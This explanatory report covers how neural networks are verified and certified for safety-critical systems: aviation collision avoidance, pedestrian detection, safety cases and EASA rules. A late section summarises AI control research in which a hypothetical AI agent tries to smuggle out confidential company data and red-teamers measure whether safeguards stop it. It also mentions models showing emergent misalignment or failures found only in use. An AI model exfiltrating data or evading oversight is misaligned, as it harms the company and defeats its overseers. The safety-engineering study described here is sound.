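Even a network that passed every check could contribute to a collision, because each property concerns a single piece of advice, while whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of them and on how both aircraft move. As of 2020, researchers had no proof that the networks would prevent a collision from every starting position.

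*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a different approach to certification by Damour, Gabreau and colleagues. Their hybrid ACAS Xu combines the networks with a conventional component, called a safety net, that guarantees safety throughout the operational design domain. A developer could, for example, divide the possible inputs into small boxes, try to prove that the network's advice is acceptable in each one, and keep the original table wherever the proof fails. If the proof failed for 5% of the table, the system would need about 100 MB instead of 2 GB. This is a sensible use of verification because it does not require the network to be right everywhere. But it requires a table of acceptable answers, and nobody has one for finding runways in images.

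### Which networks verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition. In 2026 the best program, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems in the main track (3,164 of 3,373). The participating teams voted on which sets of problems to include, so this figure does not represent networks in general. The table shows some of the results from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

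| Networks | Weights | Proved | Disproved | Total problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 18 |

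The figures are α,β-CROWN's. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that VGG-16, a large image classifier, was already among the problems in 2025.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled all of the VGG-16 problems and only 62% of the transformer problems. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which limits how many units can switch on or off. The transformers contain attention layers, which are harder to bound than ReLUs. The α,β-CROWN team also designed the transformer problems and left out those that a simpler method could easily prove.

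Most of the image problems also concern a very narrow claim, local robustness. The program takes one test image and tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. The 18 VGG-16 proofs therefore cover slightly altered versions of 18 images, and do not show that the network recognises anything in a new photograph.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. For one CIFAR-10 network in the competition, an earlier run had proved 66% of its answers correct for every change of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. This network was right on 84% of ordinary images, compared with 94% for the network that Jordan trained without this aim. For a version designed to withstand changes of 8 steps, the share of answers proved correct fell to 35% and accuracy on ordinary images fell to 57%.

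### Properties without a formula

To prove that a network has a property, engineers must first state the property mathematically. They can define "closer than 500 metres" using ACAS Xu's inputs, but nobody can write a formula for the pixel values of all images that contain a pedestrian, which is why a network is needed to find pedestrians.

Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled. Another set of cases in the competition allows the camera to move, but only by a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which is much less than an aircraft moves between two frames. The best programs proved 93 of the 100 cases and disproved six.

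A second approach replaces the camera with another network that generates images. In one problem, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. Together they form one network with five meaningful inputs, and the property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the distance supplied. The best programs proved this in eight of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. But such a proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so it excludes snow if the generator never draws it.

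Verifying networks that process language raises a similar difficulty. One set of problems uses networks that recognise questions such as "Am I talking to a robot?" Researchers represent each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, draw a box around several rewordings of it, and check whether the network classifies every point in the box the same way. The two best programs found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 cases. Some of these may be harmless, because a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence. A user could also choose a wording outside the box, which a proof about the box would not cover.

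### Rounding and mistakes in the verifier

Many verification programs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A developer can prove that 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 exceeds 1.005, but on a chip that keeps only three significant digits the total can be 1.00, which makes the proven property false.

Rounding has caused problems in the competition too. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property and another disprove it, with both counted as right. In 2026 the organisers checked counterexamples against the exact limits, using one specified version of the software that runs the networks. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so results in borderline cases may still depend on the implementation. A developer can leave a margin larger than any possible rounding error, but has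 to work out the largest possible error for the actual product, including any error from converting the weights to fewer bits.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to notice. One program, ACT, reported proving all 200 vision transformer problems, while the next best proved 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set of problems may not expose false proofs, because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The organisers want every program to eventually write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

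### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits how much higher a network's error rate can be on new inputs than on its training examples, assuming both come from the same source. Calculating it requires labelled examples, but not a mathematical definition of what the network must recognise, such as a pedestrian.

For a single function chosen in advance, the probability that its error rate on n independent examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most exp(−2nε²). But training chooses the function after seeing the examples, so the bound must hold for every function that training could have chosen. If there are N of them, the probability that any one breaks the limit is at most N exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 5% gives

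ε = √((ln N + 3)/(2n))

A network the size of one from ACAS Xu has about 13,300 weights. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2⁴²⁵⁶⁰⁰ versions of the network, so ln N is about 295,000. With a million training examples, ε is 0.38, so a network with no training errors could still be wrong on 38% of new inputs. For VGG-16, with 138 million weights and about 1.3 million training images, ε is about 34, or 3,400 percentage points, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

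Classical bounds are loose because they cover every function that the structure can compute, including functions that memorise the training examples and guess everywhere else. Training seldom produces the worst of these, but a bound based only on the size of the network cannot rule them out. More recent bounds also depend on the function that training produced. For instance, if a developer can compress the finished network to 10,000 bits, using a method fixed before training, then N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. With a million examples, ε falls to about 0.06. This result applies to the compressed network, which may be less accurate than the original.

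A separate test set usually gives an even tighter bound. The network is already fixed when the developer tests it, so N is 1, and 10,000 independent test images give an ε of 0.012. Neither kind of bound covers conditions missing from the source of the examples.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied these questions in two projects between 2019 and 2021 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. The first examined generalisation using a landing-guidance network, and EASA noted that the results rested on certain assumptions and a specific use case. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second, which used a network that detects other aircraft. It concludes that performance on unseen data can be guaranteed only if the inputs in service match the distribution identified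 during development, so the system needs to monitor for inputs that do not. It also warns that testing several networks on the same test set can invalidate a guarantee, and that developers must make sure guarantees still hold when the network runs on the aircraft's hardware. EASA now asks applicants for numerical generalisation bounds, which in practice combine theory with extensive testing.

### Interpretability as evidence

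Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms how a network reaches its answers. This is easy for the door monitor, because its nine numbers are enough to find all its false alarms without testing. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that people cannot read the weights of a deep network in this way, so a developer cannot trace a requirement to particular weights.

Heatmaps are a common substitute. They mark the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, and could show, for example, that a pneumonia network is relying on the metal token in the corner of an X-ray. But a heatmap that highlights the lungs proves little, because the network could be recognising the hospital's scanner from that part of the image. Zech and colleagues found that most parts of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

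Examining a network's internal values can sometimes reveal a problem before tests do. In OpenAI's experiments on emergent misalignment, a feature linked to unpleasant characters became more active even in models whose test answers still looked normal. However, the researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for. Explanations based on internal values are also usually incomplete. For instance, the steering vector that Blank and colleagues identified accounted for only part of a student model's preference for an animal.

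At present, interpretability is more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. It can suggest which examples to collect and which tests to run, but it does not give a failure rate, and it does not cover every input as a proof does. Cima and colleagues add that researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" in different and sometimes conflicting senses, so a developer who offers an explanation as evidence should state which claim it supports.

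An experiment can then test that claim. For example, if the claim is that a network ignores the metal token, the developer can cover the token and see whether the answers change.

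## Why these choices are hard to defend in a safety case

A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence such as test results, proofs and explanations. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly named a network's structure, training set and test set among the obstacles to making such an argument.

### Kurd and Kelly's four criteria

Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria for an acceptably safe network. The door monitor, with its first set of weights, does not meet all of them:

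| Criterion | Door monitor |
|---|---|
| The network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it | Partly: it detects every serious disagreement between readings from 0 to 1, but also stops the press for a half-open door |
| Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Yes, because its weights no longer change |
| It tolerates faulty inputs | No: with readings of 3 and 0, the press keeps running |
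| It does not create hazardous outputs | Only while both readings are between 0 and 1 |

One line of ordinary code that stops the press when a reading is outside the range 0 to 1 would deal with the last two rows. The remaining false alarms would interrupt production but injure nobody. Kurd and Kelly allow a network to compute only part of the intended function if the developer has identified and dealt with all the hazards of that part. A little algebra is enough to check every pair of readings, so the door monitor could meet this condition and have a sound safety case.

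For larger networks, developers usually have test results instead of algebra, and Kurd and Kelly did not think test results were enough. The overall error rate from a test set does not identify the remaining hazards, and varying the inputs and watching the outputs still treats the network as a black box. Kurd and Kelly wanted developers to analyse the inside of the network as well. They hoped that new designs, such as networks built from separate modules, would give the weights a meaning that people could check.

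The second criterion was mainly about networks that keep learning after deployment, where new training could make previously correct answers wrong. Kurd and Kelly suggested allowing learning only during development, and much of the later work on safety cases assumes this.

Since 2003, researchers have learned to prove properties of small networks with physical inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks. Developers can also add monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs, which helps with the third criterion. But nobody can yet analyse a network that processes camera images well enough to show that it computes the intended function.

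### The 4+1 principles

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) summarises what software safety standards have in common. It lists four principles and a fifth, about confidence, that applies to the other four, which is why they are called the "4+1" principles.

| Principle | Difficulty for a learned function |
|---|---|
| 1. Engineers define requirements that address the software's contribution to hazards | Possible for the network as a whole, for example as a limit on missed pedestrians |
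| 2. The intent of the requirements survives when engineers break them into smaller ones | The breakdown stops at the network, where training data replace detailed requirements |
| 3. The software satisfies the requirements | Tests show this only statistically, and proofs cover few useful properties |
| 4. Engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software | There is no readable design in which to look for it |
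| +1. Confidence matches the software's contribution to risk | The usual ways to increase confidence, such as structural coverage, reveal little about a network |

A developer can meet the first principle much as usual. The second and fourth are the hardest to meet, because both assume that an engineer can read the design that comes between the requirement and the finished product.

### The six stages of AMLAS

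Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to fill this gap. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, each with a GSN template for its part of the argument. The paper's example is a network that detects stop signs for a driverless car.

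| Stage | What the developer justifies | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements fall to the network | Detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames |
| 2. Requirements | A version that developers can measure on a network | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance | British road signs in every viable combination of conditions |
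| 4. Learning | The type of network, its weights and the way it was developed | A log of the reasons for each choice |
| 5. Verification | Performance on data that developers have not used | New images that include many hard cases, and proofs where possible |
| 6. Deployment | Performance in the finished system and over its life | Repeated tests on the car's hardware, then monitoring |

A requirement's meaning can get lost between stages. If a tester pools the frames from all stop signs, a network that misses one sign in 20 in every frame can still meet the 95% requirement. Mean average precision is even harder to relate to the original requirements, because it combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed detections in a single score. Paterson and colleagues therefore expect the developer to show that a score of 0.90 means the network meets those requirements.

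AMLAS specifies what developers must justify but does not provide the justification. The open questions that Paterson and colleagues list include how to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the data criteria from a safety perspective.

### One claim in the SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to the network in SMIRK, an emergency-braking system, and publishes the whole safety case. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a network with about 7.5 million weights searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. If it does, and the detection passes some simple checks, the car brakes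 as hard as it can.

The operational design domain covers only rural roads in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

One requirement is that the network misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues adapted this limit from earlier research instead of deriving it from an acceptable number of injuries. The safety case can therefore show that the network meets the limit, but gives little reason to believe that meeting it makes the network safe enough.

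The developers produced the data by putting eight computer-generated figures through 616 scenarios each, with different speeds, angles and distances. They trained the network on three of the figures, all adults. They reserved a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker for the final test, which engineers from a different company ran. This is much better than dividing the images at random. But the 208,884 images in the final test show only three figures, so they are far from independent.

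| | Network alone | With monitor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |

Without the monitor, the network made too many false detections. The monitor solved that problem but also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. With the monitor, the false detection rate and the miss rate were both within their limits, and Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

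Their published counts suggest otherwise for one of the figures, the construction worker. The monitor caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of him. SMIRK missed him in about 2,600 of roughly 30,700 images at that distance, or 8.5%, above the limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues checked the limit separately for the child, whom they considered the most difficult case, and found a miss rate of 0.81%. SMIRK's operational design domain explicitly includes road workers, but the monitor may have rejected the construction worker because nobody in the training data dressed like him.

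Another requirement, as first written, allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences had more than one miss, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The developers then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions. The car started braking immediately in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. The car was only required to brake when a collision was imminent, so both scenarios counted as passes.

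Borg and colleagues admit many of SMIRK's weaknesses. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated surroundings hardly varied, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The researchers switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres because it was unreliable there. With the monitor, SMIRK missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. They also report that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability.

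The safety case is still valuable because it is detailed enough for an outsider to find the problem with the construction worker. A summary that gave only the overall miss rate of 3.2% would have hidden it.

### Five weak steps

Several steps in SMIRK's safety case are weak, and the same steps are weak in other arguments about neural networks. One is the choice of structure, for which there is no accepted criterion. In the stop-sign example, the developers choose YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, because it has worked in similar driving applications. Borg and colleagues picked a version of YOLO for SMIRK because it balances speed and accuracy. These reasons are sensible but do not rule out faults that come with the structure.

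Zhao and colleagues divide a network's error rate into three parts that correspond roughly to the task and its data, the structure, and the training. Suppose some images are so ambiguous that no classifier could have an error rate below 1%, the best possible weights for the chosen structure give 3%, and the trained network has 4%. The ambiguous images account for one percentage point, the structure for two, and the training for one. A developer can estimate the 4% from a test, but usually not the other two figures, and so can't tell how much a better structure would help.

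The developer can answer that users face the whole 4% whatever its origin, so the structure needs no separate defence if there is good evidence about the network's behaviour. This argument is convincing for conditions that the tests cover. In other conditions, the behaviour depends heavily on the structure, so the developer should at least list the structure's known faults, such as sensitivity to one-pixel shifts, and explain how the system deals with each.

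The claim that the data are representative is also weak, because nobody can list everything in the operational design domain. The stop-sign example has six conditions, each with three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. With 300 images of each combination, enough to support an error rate below 1%, the developer would need 518,400 images, and the list still leaves out things like snow and graffiti. Paterson and colleagues accept that a complete description is particularly difficult in an open world.

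A developer can respond by making the domain smaller. SMIRK's developers could list every kind of pedestrian because the simulator offered only eight figures. On a real road, a developer can limit speed, place and weather, and relax those limits as data accumulate. This works for conditions that the system or its operator can recognise, such as fog, but it cannot keep a car from encountering people in unfamiliar clothes.

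Tests can also have the same gaps as the training data. AMLAS requires developers to keep verification data separate, and requires the people who collect it to look for realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble. This can work, since the unfamiliar figures in SMIRK's final test revealed the monitor's weakness. But all of SMIRK's data came from one simulator, which contains only what developers put into it. Tests on a real track, or with images that another organisation collected for its own purposes, would be more independent.

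Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights, so developers trace it to the data instead. SMIRK's developers drew up a table that links 12 requirements for the network to 19 requirements for the data. For example, the network must recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, so the data must include images of every type of pedestrian in the domain. A reviewer can use the table to find a requirement that nobody has addressed, but not to show that the network learned what it was meant to learn from the data. The construction worker was in the data too, though only in the final test.

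Test results are weaker evidence for a network than for a pilot. A developer might also argue that tests and experience could be enough for a network, since authorities license pilots on that basis without tracing any rule to their brain cells. But examiners have a century of experience with how people who pass a flying test behave afterwards. People also make broadly similar mistakes, whereas a network may fail on a one-pixel shift that no person would notice.

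Retraining is the last weak step, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. A developer can automate the tests and repeat them for every version, as SMIRK's scripts allow, and can keep the same argument structure while updating the results. AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update.

Experience in service is harder to replace. If a developer retrains a network that has handled 100,000 demands without a failure, the new version has not yet handled any. Zhao and colleagues' calculation, for instance, assumes that the network and its operational profile stay the same. They point to research that relaxes both assumptions, but the old record is weak evidence for the new version until the developer can show how similar the two versions are.

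### Restricting and monitoring the network

Many of these problems become smaller if less depends on the network. Zhao and colleagues describe a system where a simpler classifier takes over whenever the main one has low confidence. If the simpler one is small enough to verify formally, much of the safety argument can rest on it. The ACAS Xu design that keeps the original table wherever a proof fails uses the same idea.

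This requires a fallback that is always safe, which some systems do not have. Stopping a press is nearly always safe, but SMIRK's developers concluded that a car braking for no reason could be fatal and that the driver could do nothing to prevent it. A monitor that blocks doubtful detections makes unnecessary braking rarer and missed pedestrians more common. Making the car brake when in doubt would have the opposite effect.

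Monitors also need their own safety argument. SMIRK's monitor is a neural network trained on the same images as the pedestrian detector. It compresses and reconstructs part of a picture, and rejects the picture if the reconstruction is poor. The five weak steps therefore apply to the monitor as well.

### Overarching Properties

Another approach changes what the developer has to show. Holloway explains it in NASA's *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019). Instead of following detailed rules for developing aircraft systems, a developer would argue that the product has three properties:

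- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

This would free developers from measures that make little sense for a network, such as code coverage. But each property raises a familiar difficulty. For a pedestrian detector, intent requires a definition of what counts as a pedestrian. Correctness has to cover construction workers, because their presence on roads is foreseeable. Innocuity may be the hardest, since a network can learn things nobody asked for, as the pneumonia network did when it learned to recognise hospitals. An engineer can often find and remove unnecessary code in a program, but nobody can make a complete list of what a large network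 has learned.

The Overarching Properties therefore give developers more freedom in choosing evidence, but do not make the evidence easier to find.

### Confidence as a number

A third approach accepts that doubts will remain and tries to measure them. Suppose a safety case rests on three claims: the test data cover the domain, the network meets its error limit, and the monitor rejects unfamiliar inputs. An assessor has confidence of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 in them. If the claims are independent, the probability that all three are true is

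0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.684

or about 0.68. This does not mean that the system fails 32% of the time. It means that the assessor sees a 32% chance that at least one of the claims is false.

Engineers dispute such calculations partly because the claims are rarely independent. A gap in the data can affect the network, its test and the monitor together. Without independence, the combined confidence could be anything from 0.65 to 0.8. The doubts about the three claims are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. If at most one claim can be false at a time, the doubts add up to 0.35, which leaves a confidence of 0.65. If the other two claims can be false only when the most doubtful one is, the total doubt is 0.2 and the confidence is 0.8.

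The result can also depend on how the developer writes the argument. If an assessor gives ten independent claims a confidence of 0.95 each, multiplying them gives 0.60, but the same assessor might give 0.8 to a single vague claim that covers all ten. A consistent assessor would reach the same total either way, but people are seldom that consistent, so multiplying can penalise a developer for being thorough.

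The probability that the claims are true also differs from the probability that the system is safe. The developer could have overlooked a hazard even if all three claims are true, and the driver could still brake in time if one is false.

Graydon and Holloway reviewed methods of this kind in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They showed that the methods can give implausible results and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single number can express confidence in a safety case. They want developers to record specific reasons why a claim might be false, called defeaters, and to investigate each one. "The monitor may reject people in unfamiliar clothes" would have been a useful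 defeater for SMIRK.

Zhao and colleagues make more limited use of probability in their conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from partial confidence in a failure rate. If the evidence is not yet strong enough, an operator can accept the remaining risk, use the system under restrictions and relax them as confidence grows. This is reasonable when the restrictions limit the harm, but justifying the initial confidence still requires the five weak steps.

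### General-purpose models

SMIRK's operational design domain can be described in one paragraph. A general-purpose language model has no comparable list of conditions, and no stable operational profile from which to calculate a failure rate, because it accepts almost any text and its users decide what it is for. Paterson and colleagues say AMLAS is mainly for more traditional networks, such as image classifiers, and not for large language models.

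In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that the debate about safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) is still young. A safety case always applies to a stated context of use, and stating that context is the difficult part for these models.

Researchers have responded by making safety arguments for one kind of harm at a time. Clymer and colleagues classified such arguments in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). A developer can argue that a model cannot cause the harm, that outside controls would prevent it, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it even if it could.

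Arguments from inability, which claim that a model is safe because it can't cause serious harm, stop working as models become more capable. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI had preliminary evidence in August 2026 that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its own risk framework. OpenAI confirmed this in September in *Path to Astra*. A developer in that position has to argue instead that its controls are sufficient or that the model can be trusted.

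*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak and colleagues, outlines an argument from controls. Its hypothetical example is an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out confidential data. A team of testers builds versions of the model that deliberately try to do this, and measures how often the company's safeguards stop them. The argument needs three claims: the testers elicited the most effective attempts the model could make, the safeguards work at least as well in actual use, and the developers extrapolated cautiously from the tests. The limited setting helps, because one company with known tools and permissions is something like an operational design domain. But the second claim again depends on how closely the tests resemble actual use.

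OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. The company had given some employees access to a model designed to work on tasks for a long time, and paused access after seeing these failures. It then turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and restored limited access. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in use.

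OpenAI concluded that tests should match the kinds and lengths of task that a model is given in real use, which safety engineers would call testing to the operational profile. But a new model's profile is partly unknown until people start using it, and they may use a more capable model for different tasks. Tests based on past incidents also stop being independent evidence once developers have used them to improve the model.

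Developers may even have to make a safety case before the model exists. In August 2026, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. The company wanted to do smaller runs first and gather more evidence of alignment (that its models behave as intended). According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

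Nobody can test or analyse the final weights before a training run, since the run produces them. A developer has to extrapolate from smaller runs, although changing the data, the size or even the random seed can change what a network does. A model that can use tools during training may cause harm before the run ends, so the safety case also has to show that the training environment can contain it.

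## What certification rules ask about structure, data and tests

Certifiers judge civil aircraft software mainly against DO-178C, a standard written by an international committee and accepted by both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its requirements become stricter as the design assurance level rises from D to A. The committee wrote it with human-written programs in mind. A neural network departs from the standard at one step between the requirements and the code.

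### What DO-178C assumes

A developer starts with high-level requirements, such as "stop the press whenever the two readings differ by more than 0.5". Engineers break these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. The code must trace back to the low-level requirements, and those must trace back to the high-level ones, with a justification for any exception. Testers derive tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage.

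For the door monitor's network, "compute max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)" is a good low-level requirement because a programmer can code it, a tester can check it, and a reviewer can trace the code back to it. But nothing connects the formula to the higher-level requirement about differing readings, so the reviewer cannot trace it any further.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing a new standard for such systems, identify the same gap. According to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the low-level design that a machine develops cannot be traced directly to what the system is for. Structural coverage does not help either, because a single test can reach 100%.

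DO-178C requires low-level requirements, traceable code and structural coverage at levels A to C. At level D, the developer mainly has to write high-level requirements and test that the software meets them. This is also possible for a neural network, so level D is an attractive place to start certifying networks.

### EASA's W-shaped process

To fill the gap, EASA published a concept paper. Its second issue (March 2024) covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them under their supervision. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, which means planned actions to show that the developer found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The developer must also show that the network performs well enough, including on new or slightly disturbed inputs.

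Engineers often draw the development of a system as a V, with requirements going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. Simplified, the steps are:

1. Assign requirements to the network and define its operational design domain.
2. Collect, label, check and divide the data.
3. Choose the structure and training method, and record the choices.
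4. Train the network and compare versions on the validation set.
5. Test the chosen version on the test set.
6. Convert it for the aircraft's hardware.
7. Test the converted network, alone and then with the sensors and other equipment.
8. Check that the data and tests covered the whole domain, and verify the original requirements.

Existing aviation standards still apply to the system as a whole and to the program that runs the finished network. The new objectives cover the part in between, where developers cannot trace requirements to code. If the network fails at step 5, the developer may have to return to the data or the training method. EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new one.

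### Objectives for structure and training

The objectives for structure are the least specific. EASA asks for a description of the architecture and a record of choices such as the activation functions, the loss and the method of setting the initial weights. The developer must also define acceptable levels of robustness and stability, which EASA does not specify because they depend on the use.

A developer can therefore choose ReLUs and record the choice without explaining what the network will do far from its training data. Tests may still expose the problem, because another objective requires testing on inputs from outside the operational design domain.

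Training has to be reproducible, and the developer must analyse how stable its results are. EASA lists altered training examples, wrong labels and random initial weights as possible sources of instability. For a runway detector, the developer could train ten versions with different random seeds and compare their results on snowy runways. EASA does not specify how much those results may differ.

The developer must also confirm that the network will not keep learning in service. EASA does not yet accept applications with online learning.

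If a developer uses a network that someone else has trained, they must analyse the functions that the aircraft will not use and prepare to deactivate them. This objective is especially hard to meet because it is difficult to list what a large network has learned, and the same weights may serve both wanted and unwanted functions.

### Objectives for data

EASA is much more detailed about data. The developer first lists the parameters of the operational design domain, which for a camera can include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The developer must then write requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, labels, completeness and representativeness, and for the independence of the three data sets. Someone has to check the data against these requirements throughout the work.

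To check completeness, the developer can divide the domain into boxes, with one dimension for each parameter, and count the examples in each box. Suppose a runway detector's domain has five parameters, each divided into ten ranges. This makes 100,000 boxes. A million images spread evenly over them would put only ten in each. If the network gets all ten right in a box, the upper bound on its failure probability there is still 26%, at 95% confidence.

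EASA's less demanding objective for the final check is to cover all pairs of parameters. Five parameters form ten pairs with 100 combinations of ranges each, so there are 1,000 combinations to cover instead of 100,000.

Representativeness means that the examples occur in the right proportions. Standard statistical tests can compare the spread of altitudes or times of day in the data with the spread expected in use. If snow is one of the parameters, such a comparison would reveal a set in which 0.01% of runways are under snow when the true figure for winter landings is 10%. It would have revealed that SMIRK's training data lacked people in work clothes only if someone had thought to list clothing as a parameter.

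In its concept paper, EASA accepts that nobody can codify every possible background in an image. It also cites MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, which found that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work and has to be done case by case.

The paper lists possible data errors, including using different cameras for development and operation, and collecting data from a single source. The eye-disease and pneumonia networks had problems like these.

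### Objectives for test data and generalisation

For safety-related applications, EASA expects the test set to share no data points with the training or validation set. It might allow some overlap for less critical systems.

This is a weak condition for video, because neighbouring frames count as different data points. The developer should write a stricter requirement, such as putting all frames from one flight in the same set.

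The developer must also state a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do in service than in development, and check it with the test set. The concept paper gives this classical example of a generalisation bound:

G < √((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n)

Here G is the gap between the two error rates, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, is the largest number of examples that a structure can fit whatever their labels are. If d is 10,000, n is a million and δ is 5%, the bound is 23 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 1.2 billion examples.

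EASA itself says that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks. Until better ones exist, the developer can use a large test set to calculate a bound that does not depend on the network's size. In practice, developers therefore meet this objective mostly with test statistics.

### Objectives for conversion

The developer has to identify every change between the trained network and the one on the aircraft, and show that none of these changes does harm. EASA separates changes that may alter the network's behaviour, such as quantization, from those that should not, such as deleting data used only in training. The developer must assess the first kind as part of the learning process. For the second kind, the developer only has to confirm that the outputs stay within a stated tolerance.

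Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 for each score. The best class's score can then fall by at most 0.05 and another's can rise by at most 0.05, so the answer cannot change if the best class led by more than 0.10. The developer again chooses the tolerance.

EASA also wants the developer to run the converted network on the test set and explain any differences from the earlier results. If any checks run on hardware other than the aircraft's own, the developer must assess differences such as those between mathematical software libraries. Existing hardware guidance does not cover the peculiarities of graphics processors, so EASA says these processors will need their own guidance.

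### From guidance to rules

A concept paper is guidance, but EASA can make it binding for particular projects. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, a requirement that a regulator adds when existing rules do not cover a new feature. EASA wrote it after receiving proposals to put neural networks into aircraft systems. It requires applicants to show that they meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper.

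According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially not accept networks at levels A or B, because experience in service is limited and there are no accepted methods for assuring them. Being a small part of a larger system also does not lower a network's level.

General rules are still at the proposal stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. The notice sets out a general framework. A second notice, planned for 2026, would apply it to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

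EASA (2026) published a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026, also as a proposal, and invited comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation, where the person in charge may be far away or absent. EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposals in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities.

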